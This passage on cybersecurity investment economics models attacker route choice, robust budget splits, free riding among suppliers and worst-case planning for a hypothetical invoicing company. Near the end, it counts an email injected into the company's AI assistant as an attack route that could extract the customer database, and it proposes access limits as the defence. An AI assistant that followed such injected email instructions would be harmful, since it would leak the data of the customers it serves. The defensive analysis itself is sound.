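In the earlier model of route choice, an attacker wants a database worth 1,000 to him, and a breach also costs the company 1,000. A perimeter exploit costs him 400 and succeeds with probability 0.5, a help-desk call costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and compromising a supplier costs 150 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If the company spends nothing more on defense, he calls the help desk, and the company's expected loss is 200.

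Suppose the company can buy three units of protection, and each unit halves the chance of success on one route. Of the ten ways to divide them, the best is one unit on each route. The help desk is still the attacker's best choice, but the expected loss falls from 200 to 100. Four of the other divisions leave the loss at 200, and the remaining five increase it. For example, if all three units go to the perimeter, the attacker still calls the help desk and the loss stays at 200. If two go to the help desk and one to the supplier, he switches to the expensive but more reliable perimeter exploit, and the expected loss rises to 500.

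A company that applied Gordon and Loeb's rule one unit at a time would never buy the first unit, because neither one unit nor any two together would reduce the loss. The loss falls only with the third unit, which closes the last of the routes that an attacker would otherwise switch to. Gordon and Loeb's assumption of steadily diminishing returns fails here, so the company has to compare whole plans.

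### The best division depends on who attacks

The table gives the company's expected loss for six plans against four attackers. The attacker in each of the last three columns differs from the original attacker in one way. A breach always costs the company 1,000.

| Units of protection | Original attacker | Can spend only 50 | Values the database at 10,000 | Exploit costs him only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
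| None | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| One on each route | 100 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Three on the perimeter | 200 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Three on the help desk | 300 | 25 | 500 | 500 |
| Two on the help desk, one on the supplier | 500 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Two on the perimeter, one on the supplier | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

An attacker who can spend only 50 cannot afford an exploit or a supplier attack, so the defender's best plan is to spend all three units on the help desk. That plan would be a mistake against the original attacker, who would go through the supplier. The best plan against an attacker who values the database at 10,000 is to spend nothing on the help desk.

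The last column changes only the cost of an exploit, which AI models may be reducing. When that cost falls from 400 to 100, the perimeter becomes the attacker's best route, and the even split no longer gives the smallest loss. So a company's best plan could change from one year to the next even if its own systems stay the same.

All these figures assume that the attacker knows how the company has spent its money. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), an attacker who tries to watch the defence may fail, for example because the police are in plain clothes. An outsider can scan the invoicing company's gateway, but he can't see the rules for password resets until he calls. If he calls out of habit and never learns about the new spending, three units at the help desk cut the loss to 25. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games, the best plan against an attacker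 who watches is also sound against one who can't. This often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, for example by phoning the help desk and emailing the assistant on the same day.

### A precise plan can be fragile

The company could do better still if it could divide its units. Suppose two half units on a route together cut the attacker's chance of success by half, as one whole unit does. The company could then put two units on the help desk, three quarters of a unit on the supplier and a quarter on the perimeter. Against the original attacker, this plan cuts the expected loss to 50, half the loss under the even split. The attacker expects to make 30 from the help desk, 28 from the supplier and 20 from the perimeter, so the supplier and perimeter have little more protection than they need to stop him switching to them.

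The plan's precision also makes it dangerous. If an exploit costs the attacker 380 rather than 400, he expects to make 40 from the perimeter and switches to it. A 5% error in one estimate therefore raises the company's expected loss from 50 to 420. Under the even split, he would still call the help desk unless an exploit cost less than 170.

No company knows these costs to within 5%. Korzhyk and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders generally don't know an attacker's preferences exactly and that attackers don't always make their best response. A defender should therefore prefer a plan that works reasonably well over a wide range of estimates, even if another plan would do better were the defender's best estimates correct.

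### When it pays to wait

A company that does not know its weakest point can also let attackers find it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a defender who faces 25 possible attacks. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

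The table compares a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can add defences later. Uncertainty about attack costs rises from left to right.

| | None (0) | Moderate (1) | High (4) | Very high (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences bought, one chance only | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
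| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can wait suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to invest, but earns a higher return on security spending (52.8% compared with 31.2%). When uncertainty is high, the defender with only one chance buys nothing, because a missed weak point would make the other defences useless. A defender who can wait still has a reason to buy some protection.

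Something similar happened when British banks began requiring PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as expected, but thieves moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card much faster than the banks had forecast. Many banks later introduced devices that check PINs for online transactions. This is a clearer case of displacement than most in the criminology reviews, although it concerns card fraud rather than intrusions.

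Waiting for attacks to reveal weak points makes sense only for some losses. In Böhme and Moore's example, one attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from several. The defender also has to notice each attack, and spies may remain hidden for months. If the invoicing company's whole customer database appears for sale, fixing the weak point afterwards won't bring the data back. Böhme and Moore also leave out losses to other people, so a company could find it profitable to wait while its customers bear the losses.

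Spending earlier can provide some of the same knowledge without a breach. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done during product development. This work reduces developers' uncertainty about the product's flaws and makes attacks more expensive.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, add this pattern to Gordon and Loeb's model. Each attack makes another more likely for a while, and the defender can spend more in response. In their simulations, a budget adjusted after attacks does better than a fixed one. They have not tested this on real companies, but the result gives the invoicing company a reason to add checks in the days after a suspicious call, even if the help desk refused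 the caller's request.

### Controls that help on every route

In the budget example, each unit protects only one route, but some controls limit the damage no matter how the attacker gets in. Gordon and Loeb say their model leaves out a similar case, in which one investment protects several sets of information.

Suppose the company can spend one unit on narrowing its staff's and software's permissions so that an intruder gets only half the customer records, and that this halves the company's loss. Even if the attacker behaves as before, the expected loss falls from 200 to 100, the same reduction that the even split takes three units to achieve. Narrowing permissions also halves every other figure in the table of attackers.

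The benefit is larger if half the records are also worth half as much to the attacker. At a value of 500, the exploit would lose him money and the supplier attack would only break even, so only the help desk would still be worth attacking. The company can spend its other two units there and reduce the expected loss to 25. Real permissions may cost more or work less well, but they could be several times worse and still compete with protecting a single route.

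Separation works similarly, by keeping an intruder in one part of the network away from the rest, and it probably helped the Co-op.

The value of logging is clearer when the attacker can try more than once. After the even split, each help-desk call has a 10% chance of success, so a patient caller would eventually get in. If the company records refused calls and blocks further resets after three refusals, the caller's overall chance is about 27%. The records help only if somebody reads them, so the budget has to include that person's time.

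Recovery includes backups, spare machines and practice at using them. Economists call it self-insurance because it reduces the size of a loss rather than its probability. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* argues that the right mix of protection and self-insurance depends on the kind of threat. Backups are valuable against an attacker who encrypts the invoicing company's files, but almost useless against one who copies and publishes them.

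### Suppliers who do not pay for the damage

The company cannot buy better security for a supplier as easily as it can for its own help desk. Suppose a breach costs the supplier 50 and the invoicing company 1,000. An improvement that costs the supplier 30 would halve the chance that an attack succeeds, from 0.3 to 0.15. If an attack is attempted, the improvement saves the supplier only 7.50 on average, so the supplier has no financial reason to pay for it. The same improvement would save the invoicing company 150 on average.

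Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains how such differences affect a system that several parties protect. He distinguishes three cases:

- With total effort, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work.
- With a weakest link, it depends on whoever does least.
- With a best shot, it depends on whoever does most.

In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is. The other parties have no reason to do more than that party does, because their extra work would achieve nothing. Reliability also tends to fall as the number of parties grows, since a larger group is more likely to include one with high costs. A company with 20 suppliers that hold tokens for its customer data may gain more from dropping five it hardly uses than from sending all 20 a longer security questionnaire.

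Free riding is most extreme in the total-effort and best-shot cases, where the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Waiting three days before installing a new package is a mild form of free riding, because it relies on somebody else to find any malware first.

The law could make suppliers pay for the damage, but if they had to compensate customers in full for every breach, customers would have little reason to pin package versions or limit tokens. For weakest-link cases, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls below it pays for the other's losses. Both sides then have a reason to meet the standard.

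A small customer can put a similar standard in a contract, even though it cannot change the law. The invoicing company could require a supplier to cancel exposed keys within a day and pay for losses if it doesn't. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate, but the company can still protect itself without their cooperation by limiting what the supplier's token can reach.

### Common attacks or the worst plausible attacker?

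Many disagreements over security budgets are about which attacker to plan for. Some people want to spend according to how often each kind of attack occurs, while others want to start with the most capable attacker who could plausibly want something the company has.

The best argument for using frequency is that most companies will meet ordinary criminals far more often than spies. Breach reports and insurance claims show how those criminals get in, so a company can check whether it has the same weaknesses. Planning for the worst also has no obvious stopping point, since somebody can always imagine a richer attacker with a better exploit. A company could spend a year preparing for a foreign intelligence service without fixing a gateway flaw that criminals exploit every day.

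Breach shares describe discovered attacks on other companies' past defences. Almost a third of recorded breaches begin with an exploit, but a company that has just fixed its gateway may face more telephone calls from attackers as a result. Breach reports have no category for prompt injection, so a company that followed them would spend nothing on protecting its AI component until others had suffered losses. The most serious objection is that an average loss is a poor guide for a company that a single breach could close. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for a similar reason. They assume that a company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which is unrealistic when the loss would be ruinous.

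The attackers in the earlier table can illustrate how much the company could lose. Suppose that out of every 100 attackers, 90 can spend only 50, nine resemble the original attacker and one values the database at 10,000. The table below gives the average loss per attacker, first if every breach costs the company 1,000, then if a breach by the rare attacker costs it 50,000.

| Units of protection | Every breach costs 1,000 | Rare attacker's breach costs 50,000 |
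|---|---|---|
| Three on the help desk | 55 | 300 |
| One on each route | 102 | 224 |
| Two on the perimeter, one on the supplier | 200 | 298 |

If all breaches did the same damage, the company should divide its budget by how often each kind of attack occurs, which means putting everything on the help desk. If the rare attacker, who is only one in 100, can do 50 times as much damage as the others, that plan becomes the worst of the three and the even split becomes the best. The plan that works best against him alone, with two units on the perimeter and one on the supplier, is almost as bad as the help desk plan because it does little to stop the other 99.

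Formal theory partly supports worst-case planning. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the plan that limits the worst outcome is also the best one to commit to. But Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the security games used in practice are not zero-sum. For instance, a thief who sells stolen AI access at a discount gains less than the victim pays.

The frequency of attacks is the better guide to most of the invoicing company's spending on particular routes. The company should budget separately for losses it could not survive, by asking what a capable attacker could do after getting in by any route and paying to limit that. This usually means spending on permissions, separation and recovery, which lets the company prepare for a spy without guessing which route he would choose.

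### A procedure for the invoicing company

The company can begin by listing every route to what it most needs to protect: the customer database, the power to pay refunds and the release pipeline. The list has to include the AI assistant, which the three-route example left out. Suppose a well-tested injected email costs an attacker 30 and has a 15% chance of extracting the whole database. He would email the assistant because he would expect to make 120, compared with 80 from the help desk after the even split. The company's expected loss would then be 150 instead of 100.

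For each route, people who know it well should write down low and high estimates of the chance of success, the attacker's cost and the company's loss. Breach reports, help desk records and suppliers' past incidents can narrow some of these ranges, but the range for the assistant will stay wide. The company can then use a spreadsheet to work out the attacker's best route at both ends of each range, and reject any plan that fails badly after a small change in the estimates.

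The company should first fund shared controls, starting with the limits on the assistant's access described earlier, which would deny an attacker most of what a successful injection could gain. The other shared controls are a separate network for the database, access tokens with narrow permissions for suppliers, regular review of login and reset records, and practice at restoring systems. Gordon and Loeb's rule can help the company decide when to stop spending on a control, since the tenth refinement of staff permissions will probably save less than the first. The company can then divide most of the remaining budget among the routes and keep the rest in reserve.

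The company should then hire testers to look for a way round the plan. It should give them a goal, such as copying ten marked customer records, and let them use any route. Testers who may attack only the gateway will miss other routes that might be easier, such as a telephone call. They cannot attack a real supplier without its permission, but the company can give them a supplier's token and see what they can reach with it. They should also record how long each attempt took, which attempts failed and whether anyone noticed.

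A small test gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If one of five calls to the help desk succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. With four successes in 20 calls, the range is still about 6% to 44%. Even so, one successful call shows that the reset procedure can fail, and the reason may be in the testers' notes.

The company should replace its guesses with these results, work out the attacker's best route again, and spend the reserve on that route if the new plan proves sound. It should repeat the calculation after an attack or a supplier's breach, when the assistant gets a new tool, and when a new AI model makes exploits much cheaper.
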